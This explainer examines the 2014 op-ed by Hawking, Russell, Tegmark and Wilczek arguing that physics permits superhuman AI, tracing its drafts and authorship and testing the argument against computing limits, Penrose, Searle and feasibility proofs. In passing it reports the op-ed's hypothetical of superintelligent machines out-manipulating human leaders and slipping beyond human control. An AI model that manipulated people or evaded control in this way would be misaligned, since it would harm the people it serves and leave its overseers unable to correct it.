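# The 2014 argument by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek that physics allows superhuman AI

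## What did the four scientists publish in 2014, and where did the sentence come from?

In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a short opinion article on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It appeared first on the American news site the Huffington Post, as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, and then, lightly edited, in the British newspaper The Independent. In its best-known sentence, called the "particle sentence" from here on, they claim that no physical law rules out an arrangement of particles that computes better than a human brain.

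The sentence is a claim about physical possibility, meaning what the laws of nature allow, whether or not anyone can bring it about. The op-ed also touches on whether people can build superhuman AI and whether it would be dangerous. These three claims need different evidence, but they appear within a few lines of each other, so readers could easily think the physics supports all of them.

Only Russell worked on AI. He was a professor at Berkeley and had co-written the field's standard textbook. Hawking, at Cambridge, was known for his work on black holes and quantum gravity. Wilczek, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had won a Nobel Prize in 2004 for work on the strong nuclear force. Tegmark, also at MIT, was a cosmologist; according to the encyclopedia article *Max Tegmark*, he turned to machine learning research only after about 25 years on cosmology and quantum information.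 Physicists are well placed to judge what physical law forbids, but they have no special expertise in how soon engineers will build something or how it will behave.

### The op-ed, paragraph by paragraph

The four scientists begin with *Transcendence*, a film released in American cinemas that week, in which anti-AI activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor played by Johnny Depp. Russell recounts in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on the control of AI, that the professor's mind is uploaded to a quantum supercomputer before he dies, quickly surpasses human abilities and threatens to take over the world. The scientists write that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be tempting but could be humanity's worst mistake.

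They next describe recent progress in AI, citing self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri and Cortana. They treat these as mere symptoms of an "IT arms race" and expect much greater advances in the coming decades.

The four scientists discuss the benefits of AI before the risks. They argue that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might do once AI tools magnify it, though most people would hope to end war, disease and poverty. Success in creating AI, they write, "would be the biggest event in human history." They begin the next paragraph by warning that it might also be the last, unless people learn to avoid the risks.

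In the near term, they warn of autonomous weapons that pick their own targets, and they note that the UN and Human Rights Watch have called for a treaty against them. For the medium term, they cite the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, whose book *The Second Machine Age* predicts both great wealth and great dislocation.

The sentence about particles opens the long-term part. The four scientists write that there are "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", because they know of "no physical law precluding particles from being organised" to carry out "even more advanced computations than the arrangements of particles in human brains". They offer no further support. The claim is also much broader than the reason given for it, since a machine could outperform the brain and still have limits.

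The scientists then say that an "explosive transition" is possible, though it might not look like the film. This idea is known as the intelligence explosion, and the British mathematician Irving John Good described it in 1965 in a passage that Tegmark (2017) reprints in *Life 3.0*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The word "superintelligent" in the op-ed's title means roughly what Good meant by "ultraintelligent", and describes a machine that does better than humans at practically every intellectual task. The scientists add that the writer Vernor Vinge called the outcome a "singularity".

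The four scientists write that one can imagine such machines "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders" and building weapons that nobody understands. They add that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

The last paragraph contains the joke that people remember, which imagines a superior alien civilisation sending word that it will arrive in a few decades. The scientists say humanity would be unlikely to reply that the aliens should call on arrival and that "we'll leave the lights on", but that it is treating AI more or less this way. They complain that little serious research goes on outside a few non-profit institutes, and name four: the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for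 the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. They say everyone should ask what they can do now to improve the odds.

### Two versions, twelve days apart

Russell dates the Huffington Post version to 19 April 2014, and the other evidence fits. That day was a Saturday, the first line refers to the film opening "this weekend", and a blogger had reposted the piece by Tuesday 22 April. The Independent published its version on 1 May, under a headline that begins with Hawking's name, followed by a question about whether people take AI seriously enough.

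The London version differs only slightly from the American one, which a blogger copied in full in *BEWARE OF SUPER MACHINES* (2014). In the London text, from May, the film is "playing in cinemas", the "worst mistake ever" has become the worst "in history", and the aliens send a message rather than a text message. The name of the Cambridge centre, garbled in the American version, is correct, and the four institutes are no longer called small. An aside telling readers that the question was not only for "scientists, industrialists and generals" is missing. The order of names changed from Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and Wilczek to Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (2014). In the particle sentence, the only change is from "organized" to "organised".

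### Tegmark's earlier versions

Tegmark had published nearly the same sentence more than a year before the op-ed. In 2013, Edge, a website that puts one question a year to scientists and writers, asked what people should be worried about. Tegmark (2013), in *Life As We Know It*, answered that people are too complacent about losing the life they have. He also asks whether computers will eventually beat humans at every task. He has little doubt that they can, and the sentence gives his reason. He repeated the argument in January 2014 in an article titled "Humanity in Jeopardy". Both times, he begins the argument with a statement about brains that the op-ed leaves out.

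| | Tegmark, 2013 | The op-ed, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-in | "I have little doubt" that it can happen | "no fundamental limits" |
| What brains are | "a bunch of particles obeying the laws of physics" | No statement |
| Physical law | Nothing precludes particles "from being arranged" to compute better | Nothing precludes particles "from being organised" to compute better than brains |
| Timing | Many experts sceptical; the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts 2030 | No forecast |
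| Good's idea | The effects "will be explosive" | An explosive transition "is possible" |
| Powers of the machines | Outsmarting markets, out-inventing and "out-patenting" researchers, out-manipulating leaders | The same without the patents, plus incomprehensible weapons |
| Stakes | "best or worst thing ever" for life as we know it | Best or worst thing for humanity |
| Request | With even a 1% chance of a singularity in our lifetime, spend at least 1% of GDP on the issue | More research; no figure |

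The most important difference is that the op-ed omits the statement about brains. That statement applies physicalism, the view that everything, including minds, is physical and obeys physical law. The 2013 argument has two steps: brains are physical things that already compute, and nothing in physics makes their arrangement of particles the best one available. The op-ed keeps the second step but reduces the first to the phrase "arrangements of particles in human brains", which implicitly assumes physicalism. Someone who believes that thought needs a non-physical soul could read the op-ed without noticing where they disagree with it.

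The op-ed also left out the doubt about timing. In 2013, right after the particle sentence, Tegmark asked "But will it happen anytime soon?" and reported that many experts were sceptical, so he distinguished what can happen from what will. The op-ed moves directly from the particle sentence to the explosive transition, and its only hints about timing are the "coming decades" in the paragraph on progress and the few decades in the joke about aliens.

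One of the changes made the claims more cautious. In 2013 Tegmark thought it "quite clear" that the effects would be explosive if superhuman machines came, while the op-ed presents an explosion only as a possibility. Perhaps the four signatories found the softer wording easier to agree on, but none of them has explained the change. The op-ed's title may also go back to 2013, since Tegmark's Edge answer mentions complacency at the beginning and the end.

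### What came from Russell

The Edge answer has no aliens in it and no "biggest event in human history". Both go back to a talk that Russell gave in November 2013 at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London, to an audience made up mostly of retired people with no scientific background. As Russell tells it, he put forward five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity:

- everyone dies, for instance from an asteroid or a pandemic;
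- everyone lives forever;
- people invent faster-than-light travel;
- a superior alien civilisation visits;
- people invent superintelligent AI.

He picked the last because it would help with the rest. It could prevent catastrophes and deliver eternal life and fast travel, if those are possible at all. He then asked his listeners to imagine that aliens had sent word they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He said that there would be pandemonium, whereas the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been underwhelming. He closed by calling success the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last".

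The op-ed's turn from benefits to risks is Russell's, almost word for word, and he says the sentence came from Dulwich. The alien comparison is also his. Only in "a later talk" did he turn the exchange into a pair of emails, with humanity's out-of-office message as the reply. He gives no date for that talk, so the email version may have come before or after the op-ed's line about the lights.

All this rests on Russell's own recollection, published five years after the op-ed. It has some outside support, because CSER's announcement of a public lecture by Russell credited him with the question "What if we succeed" and with the thought that success might be the biggest event in human history. The question is certainly older than the op-ed, since the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig had a closing section on it in 1995. The remark that civilisation is a product of intelligence may also be his.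 It appears again beside the "biggest event" line in the preface to *Human Compatible*, but by 2019 he could just as well have been borrowing from the op-ed.

### Who wrote it

According to Tegmark, the piece began at the first meeting of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he was founding with his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and three others. About thirty students, professors and other thinkers from the Boston area met at his house on 15 March 2014 and broadly agreed that their first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. Wilczek suggested starting with an op-ed. Tegmark then recruited Hawking, a colleague in physics, and Russell, whom he first met in a Paris café that June, after both versions were published.

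The article went through many edits. The New York Times and many other American newspapers turned it down, and it appeared on Tegmark's Huffington Post blog. Arianna Huffington, the site's founder, put it at the top of the front page. In the book's epilogue, Tegmark calls the op-ed the institute's first project, so the film was a convenient occasion for writing it rather than the reason. Russell undersells the piece when he describes it as a review of *Transcendence*.

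Neither man says in his account who wrote the first draft. When the Independent version came out, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström noted that the newspaper presented Hawking as the leading figure, but he guessed that Tegmark had both initiated and written the piece, because it was so similar in content and style to an earlier text of Tegmark's. He was nearly right about who initiated it, since Wilczek made the suggestion and Tegmark did the organising.

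He was probably also right about who wrote the article, at least for the long-term paragraphs. The particle sentence, the lines on Good and Vinge and the list of things machines might do better than people all have close counterparts in the Edge answer. Tegmark used the argument again in *Life 3.0*, where he writes of "quark blobs" more intelligent than brains and restores the missing premise that brains are made of quarks and electrons. Shared phrases show where the material came from, but not who put it together. The article also includes Russell's passages, and any of the four may have changed any line over many rounds of editing. The record contains no earlier version of the particle sentence from Hawking, whose name came first in both bylines.

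### The institutes in the last paragraph

The author notes under the article list university posts, prizes and books, but not the authors' ties to the institutes recommended in the article's last paragraph. In a Cambridge notice of 6 May, Moss (2014) identified Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of CSER's advisory board. CSER announced the op-ed as the work of three of its advisors and a Nobel laureate.

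The four had closer ties to the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark was a founder, and Hawking was a founding member of its scientific advisory board, according to the institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*. The encyclopedia article *Future of Life Institute* lists Russell and Wilczek on the same board. The call for research therefore came from people with a stake in the places that would do it, though this has no bearing on whether the particle sentence is true.

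One of those places, the Future of Life Institute, had held its first meeting only five weeks before the Huffington Post version appeared. Its *Our history* dates both its founding and its launch event at MIT to May 2014, after the op-ed had come out twice, and its first research grants to 2015.

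## What is the argument, and does physics support it?

The particle sentence is so compressed that readers have to supply most of the argument themselves. Written out, it has four steps:

1. Brains are arrangements of particles that obey physical law.
2. What makes brains intelligent is the computation they perform.
3. No physical law makes the brain's arrangement the best possible one for computing.
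4. So arrangements of particles that compute more than brains do are physically possible.

Human brains show that physics allows human-level intelligence, because anything that exists must be consistent with the laws of physics. This inference doesn't require understanding how brains work.

Superhuman intelligence is a different case, because in 2014 nobody could point to an object more intelligent than every human. People vary in intelligence, so the average brain is clearly not the best possible, but the best human brain might still have been close to a limit. Step 3 is the claim that there is no limit near the human level, and it can be roughly tested with numbers.

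Step 2 connects computation to intelligence. Without it, the conclusion would only be about faster calculators. (Whether adding computation also adds intelligence is a further question.)

### Why think the mind is physical?

Tegmark had stated the first step outright in 2013, but Wilczek later gave the fuller defence. His *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence* (2015) started from the biologist Francis Crick's "astonishing hypothesis" that mind emerges from matter. If Crick was right, Wilczek wrote, then "all intelligence is machine intelligence", and the natural and artificial kinds differ only in how they came about. He admitted that the word "only" was a simplification. Brains run vast numbers of slow, noisy units at the same time, whereas most computers run much faster digital units one step at a time.

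In *The Unity of Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2019 book *Possible Minds*, Wilczek supports the hypothesis by pointing out that neuroscientists have run thousands of experiments without ever needing to allow for anything non-physical. Physicists shield delicate instruments from stray magnetic fields, passing cars and tiny earthquakes, but they have never had to correct for what people nearby are thinking.

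The point about instruments is weaker than it looks, because people who believe in a soul usually think it acts on its own brain, so they wouldn't expect it to affect a magnetometer across the room. The neuroscience is more relevant to that belief, though it can't rule out an influence too small for anyone to have noticed.

Wilczek (2019) added an argument from physics in *Ecology of Intelligence*, a talk for Edge. Physicists have tested the known laws in conditions far more extreme than those in the brain, which he describes as "mild temperatures, mild densities, mild everything". If those laws cover everything a brain does, an engineered object could in principle do anything a human can, and natural intelligence is "a special case of artificial intelligence".

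This only gets a machine to human level. To argue that machines could surpass humans, Wilczek pointed out that electronics is faster than the brain and corrects errors better, and that engineers can plug in new senses or abilities. These advantages are reasons to accept step 3, but they don't follow from the mind being physical.

### Does the material matter?

A computer is made mostly of silicon rather than living tissue, so the argument also needs substrate independence, the claim that a computation depends on the pattern of a system's states and not on the material that carries it. Tegmark (2017), in *Substrate-Independence*, explains the idea with sound. A physicist can work out how sound in air fades with distance or bends through a doorway without knowing what air is made of, because the only property of air that enters the wave equation is the wave speed. The sound needs some gas to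 carry it, but the same equation applies whichever gas that is.

Computation works similarly. Alan Turing proved that there are universal machines, which can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Tegmark says that a character in a computer game could never tell whether the game was running on a desktop, a tablet or a phone. Any matter can compute if it can be arranged into logic gates, connected neurons or other suitable building blocks. He concludes that intelligence "doesn't require flesh, blood or carbon atoms".

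That conclusion assumes step 2, because Turing's proof is about computations and applies to intelligence only if intelligence is a matter of computing. The proof also doesn't cover speed. A very slow universal machine could simulate a brain but might need centuries to finish one thought. Tegmark ends his essay with "Matter doesn't matter", which is right about which computations are possible. But the material does affect how many computations a machine can finish in a second, and step 3 depends on that speed.

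### How far above the brain are the limits?

One physical limit on computing is the heat released by erasing information. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the MIT engineer Seth Lloyd describes the physicist Rolf Landauer's result that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, the usual textbook figure, so it could in principle erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

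There is no agreed way to count what a brain computes, but multiplying its number of neurons by their firing rate and connections gives a rough upper figure. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, gives the brain about 10¹¹ neurons and says that fast ones can fire over a thousand times a second. Wilczek says each has thousands of connections. If every neuron fired about a thousand times a second all the time, the brain would send between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ signals a second across all its connections, though real brains send far fewer.

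Landauer's limit would therefore allow several thousand bit erasures for every signal. This suggests that brains are well short of the limit but doesn't prove it, because one signal between neurons might be equivalent to many bit erasures.

The argument doesn't depend on brains being inefficient, however, because a machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on a brain's 20 watts. With a megawatt, it could erase 50,000 times as many bits at the same temperature. The minimum of kT ln 2 also applies only to operations that lose information. According to Lloyd, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that every computation can use reversible steps, which lose no information and so have no minimum heat output. In practice, any computer makes errors, and clearing them uses energy.

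A second limit concerns speed. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system with a given energy to change into a distinguishably different state. From this, Lloyd derives a maximum of 2E/πħ operations a second, where E is the system's average energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. He imagines a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that uses all its mass-energy (E = mc², about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules) for computing. It could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

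A computer running at Lloyd's limit would be impractical. Its memory would resemble a plasma at a billion degrees, and removing its errors could take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful here. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if each stored one bit and flipped 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Getting data in and out of such a machine would still be very difficult.

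| System | Rate per second | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain, upper figure | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ | Signals across connections, with all neurons firing about a thousand times a second |
| 20 watts at body temperature | 7 × 10²¹ | Bits erased at Landauer's limit |
| 1 kg of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | Lloyd's estimate with one bit per nucleus |
| 1 kg converted entirely to energy | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | Lloyd's maximum for logical operations |

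The units differ from row to row, so the ratios are only rough. But Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is 22 powers of ten higher than the estimate for the brain. Even if the brain estimate were a billion times too low, the gap would still be 13 powers of ten.

The speed of signals is easier to compare. Nerve signals travel at up to 100 metres a second, according to Tegmark, while electronic signals move at a large fraction of the speed of light, which is 300 million metres a second. The difference is a factor of a million or more. For switching speed, Wilczek compared a transistor's 10 billion operations a second with the rate at which people stop noticing the separate frames of a film, about 40 images a second. He called the difference at least a factor of a billion, but his own numbers give 250 million. The comparison is also unfair, because noticing a flicker takes many neurons working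 together. A transistor is ten million times faster than a single neuron firing a thousand times a second. These differences show that evolution didn't use the fastest parts available, but they don't make a chip a better computer than a brain, since brains make up for slow parts by having so many of them and connecting them so densely.

### Is it true that there are "no fundamental limits"?

The claim of "no fundamental limits" in The Independent is false if read literally. Lloyd's calculations show that energy limits the speed of any computer and entropy limits its memory. The speed of light also limits how quickly a computer's parts can communicate, since light travels only three centimetres in one cycle of a 10-gigahertz processor. Wilczek himself wrote that "the speed of light limits communication" and suggested that advanced minds might therefore shrink, according to Rough Type's *AI*,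 a blog post about one of his Wall Street Journal columns.

Logic sets limits too. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever, no matter how much speed or memory the computer has.

The claim that particles could be arranged to perform more advanced computations than the human brain still holds, because the known physical limits lie far above the brain's level. If brains compute, Turing's result is no obstacle either, because it applies to brains as much as to machines. The four scientists could safely have written that there is no known fundamental limit near the human level.

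### Penrose: does thought go beyond computation?

The Oxford mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who had worked with Hawking on black holes, objects to step 2. He accepts that minds are physical but denies that they compute. Penrose (1990), summarising his book *The Emperor's New Mind*, argues that physical law may allow processes that no computer can properly simulate, and that conscious thought may use them.

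Penrose's main reason comes from the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. He argues that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so their understanding can't consist of following those rules. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, distinguishes two such arguments in Penrose's later book *Shadows of the Mind* and thinks the neglected one is more interesting. The usual reply to the familiar one is that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and a mathematician whose thinking followed a very complicated set of rules might have no way of knowing that those rules were consistent.

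Penrose places the non-computable process in "an important gap" in present understanding, between quantum theory and gravity. He therefore disagrees directly with Wilczek, who thinks the known laws are more than adequate for conditions as mild as those in a brain. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, Penrose proposed that the process takes place in microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. The proteins would enter a superposition, a quantum combination of two states at once, and gravity would eventually make it collapse. The superposition would have to last until then, but contact with the surroundings usually destroys superpositions much sooner, a process known as decoherence.

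In a 1999 paper, published in *Physical Review E* in 2000, Tegmark calculated how long quantum superpositions could last in the brain. If a neuron were both firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside its membrane, and a single collision that revealed an ion's position would be enough to end the superposition. He found that this superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and one involving an electrical disturbance travelling along a microtubule would last 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes that matter for thinking take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds, so he concluded that they are classical. He listed Hawking among the physicists who had already suspected this.

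In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński conceded Tegmark's point about neurons, which their theory doesn't rely on, but argued that he had the wrong model of microtubules. He had placed the two halves of the superposition at least 24 nanometres apart, while their theory requires a separation only about the size of an atomic nucleus. They also objected that his formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what experimenters observe. With their corrections, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. To reach 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, they had to assume that a gel of the protein actin keeps the water around the microtubules ordered.

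A more recent criticism, from Dewan's *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media* (2026), is that Tegmark treated each jolt to the system as independent of the one before, although real fluids and proteins stay correlated for a short time. In Dewan's formula, a superposition lasts for the square root of the product of that correlation time and Tegmark's figure. Dewan concludes that neurons stay classical but that nobody can rule out quantum effects in microtubules on first principles. The formula gives Penrose little support, though. With Tegmark's figure at 10⁻¹³ seconds, a microtubule superposition would last a millisecond only if its surroundings stayed correlated for 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months.

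The experiments are suggestive at best. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, review work in which light energy spread along isolated microtubules in a way that is hard to explain with classical physics, and in which rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules were harder to anaesthetise. They caution that most of the quantum evidence comes from outside the living brain. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, is much more confident and interprets the anaesthesia results as support for Penrose and Hameroff.

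Even if Wiest is right, step 2 could still hold, because a quantum process can be a computation. Quantum computers are faster at some problems, but they can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute with enough time. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025) proposes that microtubules work as quantum computers at room temperature, without Penrose's gravitational collapse. If so, the brain would compute more than estimates based on its neurons suggest. Ma and Wang put the number of tubulins, the proteins that make up microtubules, at about 10¹⁹, and report that a later version of the Penrose–Hameroff theory has collapses ten million times a second. One operation per tubulin per collapse would come to 10²⁶ operations a second, still 14 powers of ten below Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter. Penrose's argument defeats step 2 only if the process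 is non-computable, and none of these experiments tests for that.

Even if Penrose is right, he has ruled out intelligent digital computers but not intelligent machines in general. In Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, he says that someone who knew how to harness the physics could in principle build a device, perhaps not even a biological one, "that is genuinely intelligent", but that it won't happen "via computing". So he could accept a version of the argument in which physics lets particles be arranged to do whatever brains do, and do it better. That version would drop the op-ed's word "computations", and with it the reason to expect better computers to lead to superhuman intelligence.

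### Searle: is computation enough for understanding?

The American philosopher John Searle also attacked step 2, in his 1980 article *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

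Searle accepted step 1. He thought that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think. But he denied that a simulation has those powers, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* specifies that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, while a duplicate also has the same relevant physical properties and causal processes. Wilczek passes over this difference when he writes that people could in principle "duplicate, or accurately simulate" what happens in a brain, but Searle would have accepted only duplication as a way to make a machine that thinks.

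The difference hardly matters for performance, because a simulated calculation still gives the right answer, even though a simulated storm is not wet. Searle's story also assumes that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, so it can't be an argument that a machine would give worse ones. The op-ed's examples, such as outsmarting financial markets and out-inventing researchers, are all about what machines do, and none requires the machine to understand anything in Searle's sense or to have experiences. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* distinguishes intelligence, which is a matter of competence, from consciousness, which "is mostly about being".

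Searle's objection is a much bigger problem for what Wilczek and Tegmark later wrote about consciousness. Wilczek argues that an artificial intelligence could be conscious, and Tegmark argues that consciousness is "substrate-independent twice over" because it depends only on the structure of the information processing. If Searle is right, that structure is not enough for consciousness, and both of them need a further argument that the op-ed did not need.

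## Does physical possibility mean that superhuman AI can or will be built?

Physics allows arrangements of particles that compute far more than brains do. The op-ed's warnings also depend on the claims that more computation can bring more intelligence, that people can build such a machine, and that it could then set off an intelligence explosion or escape human control. None of these claims follows from physics, and people who fully accept the physical argument still disagree about all of them.

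### Does more computation bring more intelligence?

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that the laws of physics guarantee that AI is possible, and the subtitle of his essay *Creative blocks* uses almost those words. But in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues from the universality of computation, which Turing proved, that machines could not understand things that people never could.

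David Deutsch writes that all thinking is a form of computation. Human brains can perform the basic operations of a universal computer, so he argues that they can think anything an artificial mind can, given enough time and memory. Technology can supply more of both. In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, he told Patel that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same computer to speed up their own thinking. He was disagreeing with the astronomer Martin Rees, who has suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch thinks that apes mainly lack the right program. He said that, in principle, intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a human intellect.

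He also doesn't think that computing power alone produces intelligence. He uses the word "thinking" only for creating new explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses, and in 2019 he saw no AI doing this. Programmers had improved chess programs since the 1940s by narrowing the search to moves that lead towards a fixed goal. In his view, a faster chess program isn't progress towards a thinking machine, because a thinking machine would have to be free to change its goals.

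Patel objected that nobody can easily expand the speed and memory of a human brain. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* added that a universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain has, and that limited memory also limits which theories a person can hold in mind. One commenter said he could work through a huge calculation with an endless notebook and still not understand the result, like Searle in his Chinese room.

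A large enough advantage in speed and memory might be enough for superintelligence, though, so the op-ed's argument doesn't need a difference in kind. A machine that thought exactly as a person does, but a million times faster, would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. Russell made a similar point about memory in *Architects of Intelligence*, telling Ford that once a machine with general intelligence can read at more than a kindergarten level, it will soon know far more than any human ever has. Deutsch's answer is that people could have the same advantages. But universality doesn't guarantee that they would get the technology in time.

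In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016), an AI researcher in Sydney, doubts that speed adds so much to intelligence. He argues that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Human intelligence also takes years of experience and training, which a faster processor may not shorten. Speed isn't enough, as the dog example illustrates, but the designers of a machine can also change how it is organised.

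Walsh's more serious point is that intelligence, like other complex systems, may have limits that nobody would find by studying the laws of physics. His example is Dunbar's number, which comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates and suggests that humans can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. If intelligence has such a limit, the gap of 22 powers of ten between the brain and Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is irrelevant, because it is a gap in operations per second. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are near the limit, but little reason to think that they are far below it. In chess the limit is clearly above human ability, since the best programs have beaten the best humans for many years, but one game is weak evidence about intelligence in general. Walsh still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

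### Can people build it?

Something is technically feasible if people can achieve it with the knowledge, time and resources they can get. Physics permits an enormous number of arrangements of a kilogram of matter, almost none of which think. An engineer who knows that one that thinks well is possible still doesn't know how the matter is arranged or how long it will take to find that arrangement.

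Tegmark later changed the op-ed's claim about what particles can do into one about what people can do, without addressing the difference. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) wrote that no law of physics is "preventing us from building even more intelligent quark blobs". That is true, but not knowing how to build them can stop people as effectively as a law of physics. On timing, he used a different kind of evidence, reporting that most of the AI researchers at a recent conference put the odds of human-level machines within their lifetimes above 50%. Deutsch was more careful to separate possibility from timing. In an extract in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he describes one camp that thought such machines impossible and another that thought them imminent, and says that both were wrong.

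In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015) accepts that superhuman AI is possible but doubts that the possibility matters. He compares the idea of machines overtaking people to an urban legend, which mixes a little scientific plausibility ("Well, in principle I guess it's possible!") with a thrilling punch line. He thinks the idea distracts from the danger that people will hand control to machines that can't think, which could happen without further breakthroughs. Each step looks sensible, since a doctor who overrules a diagnostic system more reliable than any human risks a malpractice suit. But people overestimate what such systems understand, and they lose the skills they would need if the systems failed.

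Dennett's argument is about priorities. He gives no reason to think that superhuman machines cannot be built, and someone could worry about both dangers. He is right, though, that "possible in principle" is a poor reason for alarm, because it is true of many things that never happen.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her co-authors went much further and set out to prove that the task is infeasible. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". They grant that the mind is a computation, but deny that anyone can learn a human-like mind from data in a reasonable time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that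 takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real one:

- Dr Ingenia can draw error-free samples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation *s* with something a person might do in it.
- Any learning method is allowed, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- The finished program has to fit in a limited memory, but a suitable program exists.
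- The method needs only a small chance of success, and the program needs to do only slightly better than random guessing.

In symbols, the program *A* must satisfy Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*). Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of those a human might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the description that *s* needs. The margin over guessing, ε(*n*), may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*.

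The proof relies on a different problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Someone receives sample inputs with yes-or-no labels and must determine whether a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on these samples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat guessing, the labels must be predictable. A fast learning method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is supposed to be impossible. Van Rooij and her co-authors conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately.

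In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the Toronto computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a gap between the proof and that conclusion. The proof needs a method that can learn from any source of data that a computer can sample quickly. Human behaviour is one particular source, with a great deal of structure. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The proof therefore shows that some sources of data are unlearnable, which computer scientists already knew, but not that human behaviour is one of them. The same reasoning would rule out learning to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although programs have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

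Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. Human behaviour might still be unlearnable, but a proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like" and would have to allow for methods that suit a particular kind of data, as some neural networks suit images. Even a corrected theorem would be about imitating people, and a machine can beat people at a task without behaving like them, as chess programs do.

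Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from physicalism. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures that use language. If producing them is intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or P = NP, which would mean that many problems that look intractable have fast solutions. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. The argument is a good reason to doubt that the task is hopeless, but it can't exclude extraordinary luck, since only a planet where such creatures arose would have anyone to consider the question. It also gives little indication of how long engineers will need, since evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with.

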